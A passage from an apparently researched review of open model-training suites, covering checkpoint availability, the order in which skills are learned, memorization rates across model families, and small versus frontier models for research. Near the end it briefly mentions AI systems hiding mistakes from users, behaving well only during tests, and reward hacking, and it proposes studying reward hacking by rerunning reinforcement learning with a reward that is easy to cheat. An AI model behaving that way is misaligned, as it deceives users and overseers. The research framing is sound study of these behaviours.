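| One fifth of the way through pretraining | 0.80 | 7.10 |
| End of pretraining | 1.59 | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 6.39 | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 5.96 | 27.36 |

Mid-training raised both scores more than all of pretraining had. Part of the gain may come from practice with the format, since OLMo 2's mid-training text includes Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Either way, a researcher who studied this skill only in a Pythia-style run would miss most of its growth.

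Training on different kinds of text in different stages also complicates the difference-in-differences method, which on Pythia can use text from later in the run as a control. If the later text is better written or contains more mathematics, the estimate will be wrong. The method should still work within a single stage if the developers shuffled that stage's text.

Newer developers don't always aim for a single pass over the training data. The Olmo 3 team deliberately repeated text it judged to be good, and the K2-V2 team first removed duplicates so that it could choose how often each document appeared. In such a run, memorization and quality are hard to separate because the best documents are also repeated the most.

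### What the later open suites publish

| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints before post-training | Post-training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model | None |
| K2 Diamond | 65B | 1.4 trillion | 140 | Fine-tuning for chat |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 4 trillion for the 1B model | Throughout training, with an extra early series for the 1B model | SFT, DPO, RL |
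| K2-V2 | 70B | About 12 trillion | Training history released | SFT |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Up to 5.9 trillion | All intermediate checkpoints | SFT, DPO, RL |
| Instella-MoE | 16B, of which 2.8B active | 7.1 trillion | One for each of three stages | SFT, DPO, RL |

K2-V2 took the most compute of these, about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This is more than 200 times as much as Pythia 12B, but only about 1 percent of Epoch's figure for Grok 4.

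K2 Diamond comes closest to Pythia for tracing changes in a model to its training text. Liu, Tan and colleagues (*LLM360 K2*, 2025) published its exact training sequence in chunks that match the checkpoints. The checkpoints are about 10 billion tokens apart, five times the usual distance in Pythia, so each interval contains five times as much text that could explain a change. The team saved 360 checkpoints in the first stage of training but had uploaded only 120, because each takes up more than 100 gigabytes.

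K2 Diamond also lets researchers compare a damaged run with the repaired one from a shared starting point. Its loss spiked twice, and each time the team let the run continue for a few steps before going back to an earlier checkpoint. The team published the checkpoints from after the spikes separately. Pythia's two failed 410M runs don't allow this comparison because their seeds differ from those of the healthy runs.

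The OLMo family has offered tools for looking up the data used at each training step since *OLMo*. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the second generation's instruction-tuned models follow the published Tülu 3 post-training recipe. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists five downloads for the 1B model: the pretrained version, checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and partway through RL, and the final version. A researcher who tests all five can find the stage in which a behaviour appeared, but not whether it appeared suddenly or gradually within that stage. Instella-MoE's six checkpoints, one per stage, have the same limitation.

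Pythia still has the best public record of the start of training, with 11 checkpoints from before step 1,000. The OLMo 2 1B model has 37 early checkpoints, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used to date the onset of several skills. They run from step 0 to step 36,000 and are 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart. If induction heads form in this model between 2 and 5 billion tokens, as they do in Pythia, only two of those checkpoints fall within that period.

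Two other well-known suites, Apertus and Amber, are harder to use for tracing. Amber is a 7B model from LLM360, the project behind K2 Diamond. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) reports that the makers of both suites published scripts for collecting the training text instead of the text itself. Running the scripts now may produce a different collection, because links break and web pages change. Such differences are acceptable when studying general skills but not when testing exact recall.

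### The order of learning carries over better than the dates

A finding on Pythia is more useful if it also holds for models trained on different text with a different recipe. In the broadest comparison so far, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of ten models from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks required a single operation, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained several, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The paper defined a task's learning time as the first checkpoint with at least 80 percent accuracy.

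All the models learned copying first. Changing upper and lower case followed, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally many harder tasks. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned the tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

That average probably overstates the agreement about order, because all the tasks that a model never mastered tied for last place. If the same 45 of the 91 tasks tied for last in two models and the other 46 came in random order, the expected correlation would still be about 0.85. Models of similar ability fail at similar tasks, which may be why Pythia 1.4B agreed more closely with OLMo 2 1B (0.92) than with Pythia 12B (0.82). Repeating the calculation with only the tasks that both models learned would show how much of the agreement is about order.

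The agreement also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach such a threshold without being able to do the task. The hypothesis that models learn component skills before combined ones had weaker support, holding in 54 of 76 cases. In three cases, models learned the combined task before both of its components.

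In a second comparison, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more probability Pythia models and Olmo 3 7B give to a grammatically correct form ("I love books.") than to an incorrect one ("I love book."). In both families the preference grew quickly, then levelled off with the correct form about 30 to 35 times as probable. This happened after 1 to 10 billion training tokens in Pythia and 10 to 100 billion in Olmo 3. The start of the growth is visible only in Pythia, because Olmo 3 has no public checkpoints from that early.

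The team also compared each model's internal word vectors during training with those in its final version. The vectors settled after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in Olmo 3, about a third of the way through training in both cases. Any model's vectors must match the final ones by the end of training, and they change less as the learning rate falls, so the timing may depend more on the length of the run than on how the models learn meaning.

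Shirin Abkenar and colleagues asked Olmo 3 and Pythia models to pick three very different words from a list of ten. Across all 16 lists, the ten most varied of the 120 possible choices received just under a tenth of the total probability in both families, close to the 8 percent expected if the instruction had no effect. These results don't support the one difference in ability that the researchers report between the families. On their main example, Olmo 3 gave rising probability to the most varied choice and the Pythia models did not, which they attribute to Olmo 3's larger training text.

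The output table may follow the same pattern as grammar. He and colleagues tentatively identified a reorganization in OLMo 2 7B between steps 9,000 and 28,000, some 17 times as late as in Pythia. Most of the table's features in OLMo emerged late, whereas nearly all of those in Pythia 6.9B persisted through training. A date such as "step 1,000" is therefore specific to Pythia's recipe, and a laboratory would have to measure the timing again to know when to test its own model.

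A model's size can also affect where a training process ends. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats training as compression that discards irrelevant information. SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on 11 trillion tokens, went through phases similar to those of OLMo 2 1B but didn't get as close to the theoretical limit as OLMo 2 7B and 32B did. Training on more text evidently didn't make up for its smaller size, though the training recipes also differ.

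### Memorization in other families

That larger models memorize more is one of the Pythia findings that carries over best to other model families. Chen and colleagues applied the 32-extractable test to 20 models from six families, including all three generations of OLMo, and the share of memorized sequences rose with size in every family. In their OLMo 2 sample, the 1B model memorized 39,219 sequences and the 32B model 96,284, about 2.5 times as many. In Pythia, going from 410M to 12B is almost as large an increase in size, and it multiplies the memorized share by about 2.3.

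The level doesn't generalize across model families, whose rates differed by up to a factor of 100. Rates were highest in StarCoder, a family trained only on program code, and lowest in the first OLMo models. Olmo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size. Chen and colleagues sampled 300,000 sequences from each source regardless of how much of the training text it supplied, so these are not rates for the training text as a whole, and the sampling could explain some of the difference between families.

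They also report that free text (ordinary prose) makes up 8.6 percent of what Pythia 12B memorized and 48.1 percent of what OLMo 2 32B memorized. The second figure is doubtful because, in the detailed counts, it equals the combined share of five sources, including a collection of mathematical code (10.8 percent) and the instruction tasks in Flan (20.6 percent). Excluding those two leaves 16.7 percent. The same correction gives 8.7 percent for OLMo 2 7B, so the study's claim that larger models memorize relatively more prose still looks right within OLMo 2.

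Chen and colleagues looked for the attention heads that matter for recall by replacing the output of one head at a time and checking how much of a memorized passage changed. The most important heads were in similar layers in all the Pythia sizes but in different layers in other families. A researcher who finds recall heads in Pythia can therefore expect to find some in OLMo, but in different layers.

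Makers of popular open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen publish the weights but not the training text, which outsiders would need to sample to calculate a memorization rate. Outsiders can still check whether these models have memorized famous works. The 2025 study of copyrighted books in open-weight models found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few of the tested books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but had not memorized most of them. The training texts for K2 Diamond (65 billion parameters) and K2-V2 (70 billion) are public, so researchers could run the standard test on those models. They would need the developers' help to measure rates for frontier systems.

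### Small open models or access to large ones

Researchers who favour small models can cite mechanisms that appear in models of many sizes. Induction heads, for example, formed in Anthropic's models and in Pythia after similar amounts of text. Small models also need little enough compute for experiments that would be impractical on large ones, such as the training runs in which He and colleagues varied the learning rate of the output table in a 31M-parameter model.

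The opposing view is that the most concerning behaviours, such as hiding a mistake from a user or behaving well only during tests, occur only in capable systems after heavy post-training, so studying their mechanism requires a model that has them. The K2-V2 report argues more mildly that openness isn't enough if the model is too weak for the question.

The disagreement depends largely on whether such behaviours consist of parts that small models already have. A model may recognize a test partly through an ordinary ability to tell kinds of documents apart, which Pythia's models probably have to some degree. Researchers could study how this ability forms in Pythia, but they would have to look inside a frontier model to learn whether it uses the ability to recognize tests. Small models are therefore useful for proposing and refining explanations, but a claim about a frontier model needs at least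 one check on that model.

Olmo 3 makes part of this dispute testable. Training the 32B model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. About nine of those days, or roughly $440,000 at the same rate, went to post-training, including trials of different settings. An outside group could repeat the reinforcement-learning stage with a reward that is easy to cheat, saving checkpoints as often as it liked. If reward hacking appeared in a model of this size, researchers could do most of the work on how it develops without a laboratory's models.

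According to the Instella-MoE report, the developers of leading proprietary models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 release neither the weights nor the training data. To explain how a behaviour arose in one of these models, researchers would need checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run, the tasks and scoring rules, and the model's unedited reasoning. To test the explanation, they would have to repeat part of the run with one thing changed. Apollo Research could study evaluation awareness in an OpenAI model because OpenAI took part in the work. Researchers without the same access can't repeat the measurement.
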